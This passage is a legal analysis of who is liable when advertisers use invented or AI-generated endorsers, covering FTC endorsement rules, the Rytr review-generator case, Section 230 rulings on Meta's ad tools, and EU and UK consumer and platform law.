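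The rules for experts are stricter. Under § 255.3, the endorser must have the qualifications the advertisement implies and must have used them to evaluate the product, examining or testing it as thoroughly as someone with that expertise normally would. A doctor who approves a cholesterol drug after reading only customers' letters or a rodent study doesn't meet the standard. Dr. Nora, the invented physician in the joint capsule example, has no degree and tested nothing. Her agency also gave her a white coat, which can affect what qualifications viewers expect her to have. When the FTC revised an example about a "doctor" who endorses a hearing aid, it reasoned that viewers might not expect a medical doctor without a white coat, a stethoscope or something similar.

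A brand could try to fix this by hiring a real rheumatologist to test the capsules and having Dr. Nora present the findings. The rheumatologist would then be the actual endorser, and the dispute would be about whether Dr. Nora's appearance or story misrepresented that person. Dr. Nora could report the test results but still couldn't say the capsules had cured her own knees.

The last requirement is to disclose unexpected material connections. A robot maker's employee who praises its product on a hobbyists' forum has to disclose the job, and a blogger who earns commission on coffee makers has to disclose that. A disclosure must be difficult to miss, and online it must be unavoidable, so a line on the endorser's profile page isn't enough. In court, the FTC has the burden of proving that the connection is material.

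These rules assume that the endorser has some independence that money could compromise. Two other examples fit a persona better. In one, a trampoline manufacturer runs a review site that looks like the work of an independent institute, and the FTC calls it deceptive because the independence is false. In the other, a site ranks headphones by how much their makers pay. Disclosing the payments would not be enough, because they determine the rankings. The same reasoning should apply to a persona that appears to give its own opinion while the seller dictates every word. "Paid partnership" would be the wrong description, since it implies that the seller has a partner.

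### The spokesperson exception

A company may also speak through a character without giving an endorsement, as long as the character is recognizable as speaking for the company and does not claim experiences or opinions of its own. In 2023 the FTC tightened its example of the pain-remedy announcer by adding that the announcer does not claim to speak from personal experience.

A small change in an infomercial's script can determine whether it counts as an endorsement. If a well-known actor calls a fitness machine the most effective one "that I have ever tried", that is an endorsement, even though the actor is reading a script. If the same actor only explains who designed the machine, which muscles it works and what it costs, it is not. Fame in a relevant field can also turn a statement into an endorsement. A well-known racing driver who praises tires is endorsing them even without saying "I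 think", because viewers assume that a professional would not praise tires without believing in them.

InfoLawGroup suggests Barbie as a brand-owned character who might qualify for the exception. People know she is part of the brand, so she has no hidden connection to disclose when she promotes it. The firm says only that FTC staff guidance "arguably" allows this. FTC staff similarly say that influencers who sell their own products don't need to disclose their ownership if it is obvious from the endorsement, but do if it is sometimes unclear.

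Stacey Howard would not have qualified, because disclosing an affiliation doesn't turn a false personal story into company speech. She introduced herself as being "with AF Plus", so listeners could tell she represented the company, but she then falsely claimed to have lost weight on the pills.

The exception removes the requirements that depend on an endorser, such as giving an honest opinion and disclosing connections, but not the duty to tell the truth about the product. In another AF Plus advertisement, a purported company spokesperson called the capsule a "proven breakthrough in weight loss" without claiming to have used it. The FTC also listed that statement among the false or deceptive claims, alleging that the agency had no studies of the product and knew of none.

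Lil Miquela is an endorser when another company pays her owner for a post. Her followers know her for her music, clothes and personality. Many know she isn't human, but a sponsor's message can still appear to reflect a view other than the sponsor's when she delivers it. Her operator should disclose the payment and avoid suggesting that she wore, tasted or felt the product. The FTC has published no test of whether people who know she is fictional believe she has opinions. If her owner openly used her to advertise its own business, she would be much more like Barbie, a character who advertises her owner's products.

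An invented customer is almost never a spokesperson, because it is meant to seem unconnected to the seller. It could fall outside the Guides if viewers recognized the scene as fiction, as with the two supermarket shoppers who discuss detergent. But the Danish companies' generated customers and Medvi's "Melissa C" had names, stories or results that encouraged people to believe they were real.

Dr. Nora's video fails for the same reason, and she also claims a medical degree. Moving her to the chat window on the brand's website helps a little, because customers expect what they read there to come from the company. But she still isn't a spokesperson as long as she keeps her title and her story about the cured knees.

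### What each party has to know

The FTC sets out the liability of advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries separately in § 255.1, and it doesn't hold all three to the same knowledge requirement.

| Party | What it may be liable for | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Misleading or unsubstantiated statements made through endorsements; undisclosed connections | None required |
| Endorser | False statements, including a false claim to have used the product; unsupported claims that go beyond personal experience; undisclosed connections | Often "knows or should know"; a non-expert can also be liable for claims that lack support |
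| Agency or other intermediary | Its role in creating or spreading deceptive endorsements; spreading them without needed disclosures, or hiring and directing endorsers who omit them | "Know or should know" for deceptive claims |

For example, a drug company might ask a dermatologist to post that its acne treatment is "clinically proven" to work. If the company supplies a study with glaring flaws, both are liable, because a dermatologist should have spotted the flaws. If the company supplies a study that looks sound and hides a better one that found no benefit, only the company is liable.

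An advertiser can be liable even if it has no connection to the endorser. If it retweets a stranger's praise or reprints a stranger's review in an advertisement, the FTC treats the praise as an endorsement and holds the advertiser responsible for it. One commenter thought this unreasonable and proposed that advertisers be liable only for endorsers under contract, and only if the advertiser had told them to make a false claim or had failed to instruct and correct them. The FTC rejected the proposal and expects advertisers to be responsible for their endorsers and to monitor them.

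Agencies have a knowledge defense, but it is hard to use for a character they made up. Marketing Architects could not have believed that Stacey Howard was a satisfied customer. The regulators needed more evidence to show that the agency should have known the pills' benefits were unproven, and they had plenty. The FTC alleged that in 2006 and 2008 the client forwarded the agency warnings from the client's lawyers about missing evidence. In 2011 a radio station refused to run one product's advertisements without proof, and an account manager noted in the agency's database that the product had none. In 2014 the agency's chief financial officer signed for a copy of an FTC order against another of its diet clients.

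Commenters also worried that "intermediaries" could mean almost anyone. The FTC responded that it meant advertising agencies, public relations firms, review brokers, reputation management companies and "other similar intermediaries". It said this last phrase does not cover a firm that merely provides production services, has no part in developing the content and doesn't directly know whether the statements are accurate. Dr. Nora's agency devised her character and wrote her script, so this exclusion does not apply to it.

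### The duty to monitor

The FTC recommends that advertisers instruct their endorsers, monitor them and fix problems. FTC staff advise companies to tell the members of their marketing networks which claims the company can support and how to disclose their connections to the company, search periodically for what members are saying, and act on anything questionable. Staff say a network that sells health products may need more supervision than one that sells fashion. If posts disappear within a day, or regular monitoring is too much work, they recommend approving posts in advance.

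FTC staff say that delegating work to an agency "doesn't relieve you of responsibility under the FTC Act", so they advise companies to ask their public relations firms for regular reports and to check the network themselves. The Danish companies that blamed outside agencies for their fictional customers would have a poor defense under this guidance.

An advertiser with an excellent monitoring program can still be liable for a false endorsement that slips through. The program does make a case less likely, and staff say that one rogue influencer is unlikely to trigger enforcement against a company with reasonable controls. The agency uses its discretion to be lenient in such cases. A brand that runs forty scripted avatars has little claim to that leniency because it can read every script before publication, which is rarely possible with forty human influencers.

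### When there is no endorser to sue

In an ordinary endorsement case, the person on screen knows whether they used the product and can be liable for lying about it. Dr. Nora can't be sued, and no sentence in the Guides puts her operator in her place. InfoLawGroup writes that creators of virtual influencers are now "officially liable" for false claims that the character used a product. This overstates what a nonbinding guide can do, but the operator is probably liable anyway. It is a person or company that published the false statement, and Section 5 applies to its own deceptive practices whatever the Guides call it.

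The persona's operator usually fits an existing category. A brand that runs the persona itself is the advertiser and is liable regardless of what it knew. An agency that runs it is an intermediary and knows the character is invented. An independent creator who posts through an invented Amish woman and earns commission is best described as an endorser posing as someone else, or as a seller. FTC staff take the second approach to participants in multi-level marketing, who are recruited to sell directly to the public. They say that participants would generally be liable as advertisers for their own misrepresentations and are usually also acting as the company's agents.

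Regulators lose little when they can't pursue the endorser, since staff say they usually focus on advertisers and their agencies anyway. The greater loss is a person who might refuse to make the claim. A dermatologist with a license and a reputation has reasons to read the study, and a disappointed customer may decline to say that a cream worked. Endorsement law is effective partly because of these people. When a brand replaces them with a persona, the legal duties stay the same, but fewer people can object before publication.

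Holding the advertiser responsible also depends on finding one with money. The judgment against Direct Alternatives equaled its sales of two kinds of pill over about three years, less refunds, but the court suspended most of it once the defendants had handed over specified assets. Suing the agency recovered another $2 million, which is a good reason to pursue agents as well as principals. Regulators can also pursue the people who run a company. Mondaq describes a proposed FTC order against Publishing.com, over earnings claims, testimonials and undisclosed connections, that binds named individuals as well as the business and includes $1.5 million in monetary relief. None of this helps much against an anonymous limited liability company that closes when the first letter arrives. In a notice about a possible rule on fake reviews, the FTC (2022) conceded that its guidance would not deter "truly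 bad actors".

### Affiliates the brand did not direct

Many of the documented personas came from affiliates, and the companies whose products they sold denied directing them. A company's responsibility depends first on whether the advertising is attributable to it. In one of the Guides' examples, a dog owner buys a new food with their own money and praises it online. The manufacturer isn't responsible, because the owner is connected to it only as a customer. But FTC staff say a company that sends influencers free products they didn't ask for is "still on the hook" for their deceptive claims. An affiliate who earns money on every sale has a much stronger tie to the company than those influencers do.

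Someone who copies the Dr. Nora clip without joining the brand's affiliate program is more like the dog owner. The brand would still be responsible for making the clip, but not necessarily for a new lie that person adds in the caption. Full Fact's investigation of Wellness Nest stalled on this kind of question.

The most useful precedent for networks that knew what their affiliates were doing is the Second Circuit's *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016). LeanSpa, which sold weight-loss and colon-cleanse products, hired LeadClick to find affiliates who would advertise them. LeanSpa agreed to pay LeadClick a fee, typically $35 to $45, for each person who signed up for a free trial, and LeadClick owed 80% to 90% of that to the affiliate. Some affiliates built fake news sites, with photographs of supposed reporters who claimed to have tested the products and comments from invented consumers. An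 FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites that had each sent LeanSpa at least 1,000 people through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

LeadClick had not built any of them, but its employees had helped. One told an affiliate that news-style pages were "totally fine". When another affiliate nervously considered removing the fake reporter's picture, an employee advised keeping it and adding the word "advertorial". Another employee thought a claim of losing 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would be "much more realistic" than a larger one. LeadClick's standard contract also required affiliates to submit their pages for approval.

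The appeals court upheld the judgment against LeadClick, which the lower court had entered without a trial. According to Manatt's *Second Circuit Affirms Liability for Manager of Affiliate Marketers*, the court held that a defendant who knows of a deception is liable if it either participates directly or has authority to control the deceptive content. Tushnet (2016), a law professor, stresses that a company that knows about the deception and could control it, but doesn't, is liable for its own deceptive practice rather than for aiding somebody else's violation.

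Goldman disputes that reasoning in *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, calling it "bizarre and overly expansive" to describe liability for allowing a third party's misconduct as direct. The criticism has some force when a company had power over an affiliate and did nothing. It is less convincing as a defense of LeadClick, whose staff recruited the affiliates and suggested changes to their false pages.

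The decision would be dangerous for a brand that knows its affiliates use invented doctors. Medvi's fine print about "actors or AI portraying doctors" is the sort of evidence a regulator would cite to show knowledge, and the rapid fall in its active advertisements after a reporter called might be relevant to control. If Ambrosia coached creators in a private Discord channel, as Humann alleges in the Rosabella lawsuit, that would look like participation. No court has reached either conclusion, and a lawsuit between competitors may involve a different legal test from an FTC case. What counts as control is also open to argument. Most brands can stop paying an affiliate, but LeadClick had a contractual right to approve its affiliates' pages.

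The view that existing law is enough has the least authority behind it when a brand truly didn't know what its affiliates were saying. Under the Guides, the brand is still liable for its endorsers' claims. *LeadClick* doesn't settle whether a court would agree, because the company in that case was an intermediary and knew a great deal. If courts required knowledge from brands too, a careful company could end up worse off than a careless one, since reviewing affiliates' scripts creates evidence of both knowledge and control. The FTC avoids this by making ignorance no defense for advertisers and treating good supervision as a reason not to sue. This is sensible, but it rests partly on a guide that doesn't bind judges.

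### Traders in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A persona's operator rarely escapes responsibility by working from another country. FTC staff told a video blogger in London that US law applies if it is reasonably foreseeable that sponsored videos will reach and affect American consumers. They added that Britain and many other countries have similar rules.

The main European law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each EU member state has written into national law. Its duties fall on the "trader", meaning anyone acting for business purposes and anyone acting in a trader's name or on a trader's behalf. A brand and the agency that runs its persona can therefore both be traders. Because the directive has no separate category for endorsers, applying it doesn't require deciding whether Dr. Nora has opinions. Authorities can order a trader to stop a misleading practice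 without proving intent or negligence. They can also demand evidence for the trader's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

Under the directive, a practice is usually unfair if it would mislead the average consumer, or the average member of a targeted group, into a decision they would not otherwise have made. But the directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, and several of these fit invented endorsers well. A trader may not falsely represent itself as a consumer, commission false consumer reviews or endorsements, or falsely claim that a product can cure an illness. For these practices, authorities don't have to show that an invented customer changed anyone's decision, whereas an American regulator has to establish materiality, though it can often presume it.

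The EU's Court of Justice has also held that giving a customer wrong information can be a misleading practice even if it is unintentional and affects only one person. In that 2015 case, a Hungarian customer of the cable company UPC Magyarország had asked which period an invoice covered, and the company gave the wrong date.

Britain inherited these rules and rewrote them in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair trading took effect in April 2025. The Act still defines a trader broadly, covering both businesses that act through others and those who act on their behalf. It also bans posing as a consumer and commissioning fake reviews. The largest change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now find that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first. The FTC has no comparable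 power over a first offense under Section 5.

Affiliates are still difficult to deal with under both laws. An affiliate who sells through an invented doctor is clearly acting for business purposes and is a trader in their own right. Whether the affiliate is also acting on the brand's behalf depends on their arrangement. A brand that pays commission but gives no instructions can dispute that the affiliate acts for it, much as Ambrosia and Medvi have in the United States.

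## The view that AI tool makers and platforms share responsibility

The seller behind an invented endorser is often hard to find, or has no money left by the time a regulator finds it. The companies that generate the faces and carry the advertisements are fewer and easier to reach. Harry Chang's Rosabella advertisement, for example, depended on Google, HeyGen, ElevenLabs and TikTok, which all have known addresses and paying customers. Each also serves many other sellers, so a change in what one of them allows could prevent more deception than a judgment against one supplement brand.

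A stock fraud on Facebook and Instagram shows why victims pursue parties other than the seller. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* describes advertisements that used the name and image of Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America executive, to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where operators allegedly coached them to buy a Chinese penny stock and sold their own shares as the price rose. Investors say they lost more than $300 million. US prosecutors indicted seven people, all based in China. The government won more than $200 million in civil forfeiture, but an investor who wants to sue has few realistic options other than Meta, which owns all three services.

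Platforms also earn money from these advertisements. Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026. *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a statement from the county's outside lawyers, BLB&G, summarizes the allegations. The county says Meta tracks up to 15 billion scam ads shown to users every day and earns about $7 billion a year from prohibited advertising. It also says that when Meta's systems flag an ad as a likely scam, Meta often charges the advertiser more instead of stopping the ad. Meta replied in the Miami Herald that it fights scams aggressively because they are bad for its business.

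The main American theory of liability for tool makers is means and instrumentalities, under which a firm that supplies others with the tools to deceive can itself violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. A company is not liable merely because it is easy to find and well paid.

### Rytr's review generator

The best test of that theory for generative AI is the FTC's case against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC reached a settlement with Rytr in 2024 and set it aside a year later.

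Rytr, an AI writing tool, offered 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one option was "Testimonial & Review". The user chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, entered a few keywords or a title, and received up to three reviews. Subscribers paid $9 a month for a limited amount of text or $29 for an unlimited amount, and the company earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023.

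The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, alleged that the tool made up important details. When one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review written as if by a thrilled dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of a roof inspection and got one written as if by a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years.

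Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, far more than any customer could need. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another produced 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A third subscriber had signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

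The FTC brought two charges against Rytr. It alleged that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to write false reviews, a theory of liability called means and instrumentalities. It also alleged that offering the tool was an unfair practice, a separate violation of Section 5 that doesn't require the defendant to have misled anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC said the review tool had no or almost no legitimate use.

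Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of December 16, 2024, banned the company from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating customer reviews or testimonials. The order was to last 20 years and required no payment. Three commissioners supported it, and Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

### The dissents and the reversal

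*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) traced the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. Retailers knew the truth but shoppers didn't, and the Court held that the manufacturer had supplied the means of defrauding the shoppers. The FTC later used the same theory against makers of punchboards, a lottery game that shops used to sell merchandise, and against suppliers of false marketing material, such as Regina with its fictitious list prices.

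Ferguson argued that Rytr was different because it had made no false statement and its tool had honest uses. For a product with both honest and dishonest uses, he thought the FTC had to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. His main precedent was a case about a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew the firm was using it to deceive buyers, and did nothing. Without a knowledge requirement, he wrote, the FTC could treat the makers of pencils, printers and billboards as lawbreakers.

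*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) focused on unfairness. Holyoak argued that the injury was speculative because the FTC had not alleged that anyone had ever posted a Rytr review. She also thought a drafting aid could improve honest reviews. For example, a dog owner who reads a draft about reduced shedding might remember that their own dog has been shedding more, and mention that in the review.

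Ferguson later became chairman. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador voted 2-0 to cancel the Rytr order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* notes that this was the agency's first action under the plan.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* keeps the doctrine but describes at least three situations in which it may apply:

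- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The two commissioners concluded that the allegations against Rytr fit none of these. They also rejected the unfairness charge, for much the same reasons as Holyoak.

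### Who had the better of the argument

Consumer groups had answered most of the dissenters' points in November 2024, before the order became final. On lawful uses, Consumer Reports (2024) argued that honest customers had little reason to use the tool because they would have to replace most of the invented details with real ones. Truth in Advertising (2024) observed that Rytr marketed itself to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs, and that ordinary customers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews.

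These are good arguments, and the reversal deals with them poorly. The commissioners wrote that the 2024 complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, creating an editable first draft. But the paragraph they cite says only that the tool produced genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little effort, and doesn't mention editing.

The dissenters had a stronger argument about proof of harm. Consumer Reports correctly replied that the statute covers practices that are merely likely to cause injury. Still, the FTC had records of reviews for specific garage door companies in Beverly Hills, Grand Rapids and a dozen other cities. It should have been able to search review sites for matching text, and one published example would have made the case much stronger.

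The two sides disagreed less about the legal standard for knowledge than about what the records proved. No one person could have 83,000 honest experiences with moving companies, so anyone at Rytr who looked at that account would have had reason to suspect fraud. But the FTC didn't allege that anyone had looked, or that Rytr knew what became of the text. A narrower case, about continuing to serve such accounts without checking them, would have been easier to defend than a ban on the whole feature. Consumer Reports suggested a remedy that would fit the narrower case, a limit on how many reviews a user can generate for the same product.

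No court ruled on any of this. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the FTC's reversal as a change in the agency's priorities, and a future commission could change them back.

### Services that sell ready-made avatars

An avatar service provides a library of presenters, and the customer picks one and types a script. Under the 2024 theory, a general avatar service would probably be safe, because companies also use presenters for training videos and product demonstrations. A service that sold "customer testimonials" from people who don't exist would be at serious legal risk, because its most obvious use would be deceptive and it could produce thousands of fake testimonials.

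The 2025 order is much more favorable to such services, but it doesn't protect all of them. If the software also writes the script, for example by turning a link to a product page into a satisfied customer's story, the service looks like a supplier of deceptive marketing material. If the customer writes the script, the FTC would have to show that the service was inherently deceptive or that the supplier had the necessary knowledge.

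It would be difficult to prove that AI avatars are inherently deceptive, because they have honest uses. A business could use an avatar to read out a real customer's review and disclose that the face is AI-generated. Even an avatar in a white coat could appear in a hospital's training video.

The supplier's knowledge is a more promising basis for a regulator's case, because avatars differ from Rytr's drafts. A real dog owner could, in theory, have had the experience Rytr described and honestly posted the review. When an avatar says "I took these capsules and my knees stopped hurting", the supplier knows that the speaker isn't a real person and never took the capsules. The video is also ready to publish, so the supplier can't easily call it a first draft. The supplier may not know whether the words came from a real customer, whether the advertiser will add a disclosure, or what the script says,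 though a company that screens scripts before rendering them would at least know the script.

The supplier's terms of service and advertising could both be evidence. A clause against fake testimonials helps a supplier that enforces it, but helps little if staff see violations and keep rendering the videos, and even less if the home page promises realistic customer testimonials. Rytr's marketing hurt it in this way. Consumer Reports found an archived page telling users they could "quickly write candid testimonials and reviews" in four easy steps, which did not include editing. The 2024 order also defined the banned services partly by how a company promotes them, so two services with identical software could have had different obligations.

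Dr. Nora's agency would gain nothing from a finding against its avatar supplier, because a second liable company doesn't excuse the first.

### Section 230 and advertisements a platform helps to write

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This defeats many civil claims against platforms over fraudulent ads, but it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions. It also doesn't protect a brand whose own advertisement is false.

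The protection depends on who created the content. The statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a platform and an advertiser can both be responsible for the same ad. In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

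On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, applied that test to Meta in two cases and reached opposite results. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors in the penny stock promoted with Subramanian's image said Meta's advertising tools had helped build the ads. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes three of these tools. One chooses an ad's format, another mixes and matches the advertiser's images and text, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to produce new text and images.

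A Reuters reporter had tested Advantage+ Creative by asking for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool also suggested "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from "our proven system", neither of which the reporter had written. Judge Seeborg held that the investors had plausibly alleged that Meta created some of the false statements itself, and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

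In *Suddeth v. Meta*, two financial advisers complained that scammers had used their likenesses in similar ads, which Meta's algorithms had spread. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026), Seeborg dismissed this complaint because the scammers alone had chosen to use the likenesses and lie about the endorsements, and Meta's tools for distributing ads were neutral.

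Together, the rulings suggest where Section 230's protection might end for a persona. The law would probably protect Meta if it only showed the Dr. Nora clip to older people with sore joints, but it might not if Meta's software wrote the line about her knees. A tool that turns the advertiser's own script into a video of a doctor would be a harder case. The advertiser supplied the words, but the software supplied the face and the white coat, which are part of the deception because they make her look like a physician.

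The *Bouck* ruling is a weak precedent, however. Seeborg was deciding whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true, and on June 11 he dismissed the case under a 1998 federal law that bars many state-law suits over false statements connected with buying securities. He reasoned that if Meta had written some of the false statements, the law barred the suit. Goldman reports that a July ruling ended two similar cases in the same way. That law wouldn't affect someone who bought joint capsules, so the reasoning about Section 230 could matter more in cases about consumer products than it did for the investors who won the ruling.

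Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning will last. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, call it "unprecedented" to treat an ad that a third party generated with Meta's tool as Meta's own creation. They say the judge could have relied on the narrower idea of material contribution. Another California judge had already gone that far in 2024, letting the mining magnate Andrew Forrest proceed against Meta over fake cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness. That case had reached the exchange of evidence by the time of American Banker's report. Goldman told the publication that both decisions were outliers.

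Most of the recent rulings support Goldman. In June 2026 a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudsters' Facebook ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In September another judge held that Section 230 barred a proposed class action against Google over cryptocurrency scam apps, though Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* notes that the plaintiffs may try again. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the *Suddeth* advisers, who did try again, dropped their claims about the ads and now say the impersonation took place in encrypted WhatsApp chats. That makes their case harder, because Meta had no part in writing those messages.

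Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* points out that Alphabet, Snap, TikTok and X, like Meta, build generative AI into their advertising products. As platforms generate more of the ads they carry, it becomes harder for them to claim that all the content came from someone else.

### What a platform knows about an ad

Even without Section 230 protection, a platform is liable only if the plaintiff proves a legal wrong. In California, a claim for aiding a fraud requires proof that the platform actually knew about the fraud.

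Judge Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew, because the ads were "facially ridiculous" and had passed through its review system. One ad promised daily returns several times what American shares earn on average in a year. Meta objected that software had done the reviewing, but Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and couldn't plead ignorance on that basis.

Goldman criticizes the judge for taking only a few superficial lines to decide when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet argues that the ruling penalizes Meta for having an automated review when having none would have been safer. She also points out that if an ad was so absurd that Meta must have recognized the fraud, the plaintiffs will have difficulty explaining why a reasonable investor believed it.

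It would be harder to prove that a platform knew an invented doctor was fake. A woman in a white coat recommending a capsule looks plausible, and real doctors do endorse supplements. The platform would need to check whether she exists, or at least notice that several "doctors" share a script. Proving knowledge would be much easier after someone had reported the account, as David Taylor-Robinson's university did over the altered videos of him.

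### Platforms' own labeling rules

Platforms already have rules that cover synthetic people. TikTok requires users to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. Meta adds an "AI info" label to many ads made with its own generative tools. A platform can label the output of its own software fairly reliably, but for anything made elsewhere it relies on the uploader's honesty, hidden markers in the file, or detection software. A seller who has invented a doctor has little reason to disclose that the doctor is AI-generated, which may be why TikTok labeled some Rosabella videos and missed others.

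A customer who relied on the absence of a label would struggle to sue the platform for breaking its own rules. Goldman explains in *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230* that the Ninth Circuit has held that Section 230 doesn't block contract claims over scam ads. But the customer must first identify a promise the platform made. In *Bouck*, Seeborg read Meta's terms as imposing duties on users but stating only aspirations for Meta. Meta made a similar argument in another case in September 2026, saying that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

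### The Digital Services Act

The European Union makes some of these duties law. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, still protects companies that host other people's content from liability for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they do. Anyone can send a platform a notice, and a sufficiently clear notice counts as knowledge. The Act doesn't require platforms to monitor everything users post.

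This protection has a limit that resembles the reasoning in *Bouck*. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can't rely on the protection for listings it has actively helped with, for example by optimizing their presentation. A tool that writes a seller's ad seems to go further than that.

The Act is most useful against anonymous sellers. Article 26 requires platforms to label each ad and show on whose behalf it appears and, if different, who paid for it. Article 30 requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and identification before they can sell to consumers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also keep a public, searchable archive of ads. Ordinary posts, such as those of Melanskia, the AI-generated Amish woman, enter the archive only if the poster declares them commercial.

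The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to public health and consumer protection. The Act lists prominent labels as one possible measure for deepfakes, which it describes as content that resembles *existing* people, objects, places or events. That description fits a copy of a real professor better than an invented physician. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. The fines punish failures in a platform's own procedures and don't make it responsible for each false claim in an ad.

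### Would liability suppress lawful tools?

The main objection to holding tool makers and platforms responsible is that honest users would suffer for other people's fraud. Ferguson warned that the theory in the Rytr case would let the FTC ban Photoshop because somebody had faked a celebrity endorsement with it. He also saw a threat to free speech, since a writing tool helps people speak. Holyoak added that companies watch settlements closely and may abandon useful products out of fear, even if no court would have ruled against them.

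Consumer Reports replied that suppliers wouldn't be liable for every misuse. Under the unfairness test, the FTC has to weigh a product's benefits, so a company need only take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. As precedent, the FTC won a case against Qchex, an online service that let customers create checks on any bank account without verifying that it was theirs. Checks are lawful, but Qchex had ignored an obvious and inexpensive safeguard. On free speech, the group noted that the Constitution doesn't protect deceptive business practices. Truth in Advertising pointed out that the order didn't apply to Rytr's 40 or so other tools, including its generators for social media and Google ads.

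The objection is strong against banning a tool because someone might misuse it, but much weaker against requiring a supplier to act on what it already knows. An avatar company that closes an account after seeing forty fake doctors barely affects its honest customers. But a rule based on knowledge can encourage companies not to look, which is Tushnet's concern about penalizing Meta for reviewing ads. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a platform doesn't lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. American law on means and instrumentalities has no equivalent, though its "reason to know" standard gives suppliers less to gain from ignorance.

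Rules aimed only at specialized tools would also be easy to avoid. When Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington, it wrote them and praised particular dishes. Chang didn't need a testimonial generator for his Rosabella advertisement either. Consumer Reports accepted that general-purpose systems are harder to judge, because anticipating every abuse is more burdensome and restrictions can block good uses.

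## The view that audiences must be told the person is artificial

Advertisers, tool makers and platforms are seldom liable for a persona whose message misleads nobody. Suppose an accounting software company generates a presenter who describes the program accurately and doesn't claim to have used it. Viewers may wrongly believe she is a real woman, but an American regulator would struggle to prove that this belief affects whether they buy the software. Supporters of a general duty to label think the company should still have to tell viewers that she is artificial.

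### The case for labeling an honest advertisement

Some supporters argue that people have a right to know. When the European Commission published a code of practice on AI labels in June 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that Europeans "have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" comes from AI (reprinted in CEPIC's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). She thought this especially important for content that can shape public debate, which a software advertisement seldom does.

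New York legislators gave a different reason. In the official justification for the state's labeling law, quoted by the law firm MSK, they wrote that synthetic performers and manipulated media "undermine one's ability to accurately distill fact from fiction" if viewers get no notice. This argument makes most sense if the harm accumulates. One unlabeled presenter does very little damage, but people who have seen thousands may stop trusting real presenters.

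SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, supported the New York law. Its members lose work when a brand generates a performer instead of hiring one, and a compulsory label makes the substitution visible. That interest is legitimate but has little to do with whether customers have been misled. Consumer groups have tended to focus on deception. The Danish Consumer Council, for example, objected to the AI-generated customers it reviewed because they misled people, an objection that wouldn't apply to the accounting software presenter.

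A labeling law is also easier for regulators to enforce. To bring a deception case over Dr. Nora, the invented physician in the joint capsule example, the FTC would have to establish what her video claims, that the claims are false or unsupported, and that they matter to buyers. Under a labeling law, an official needs to show only that she is synthetic and that the advertisement doesn't disclose it. Proving that she is synthetic can still be difficult if the seller denies it and the fake is convincing.

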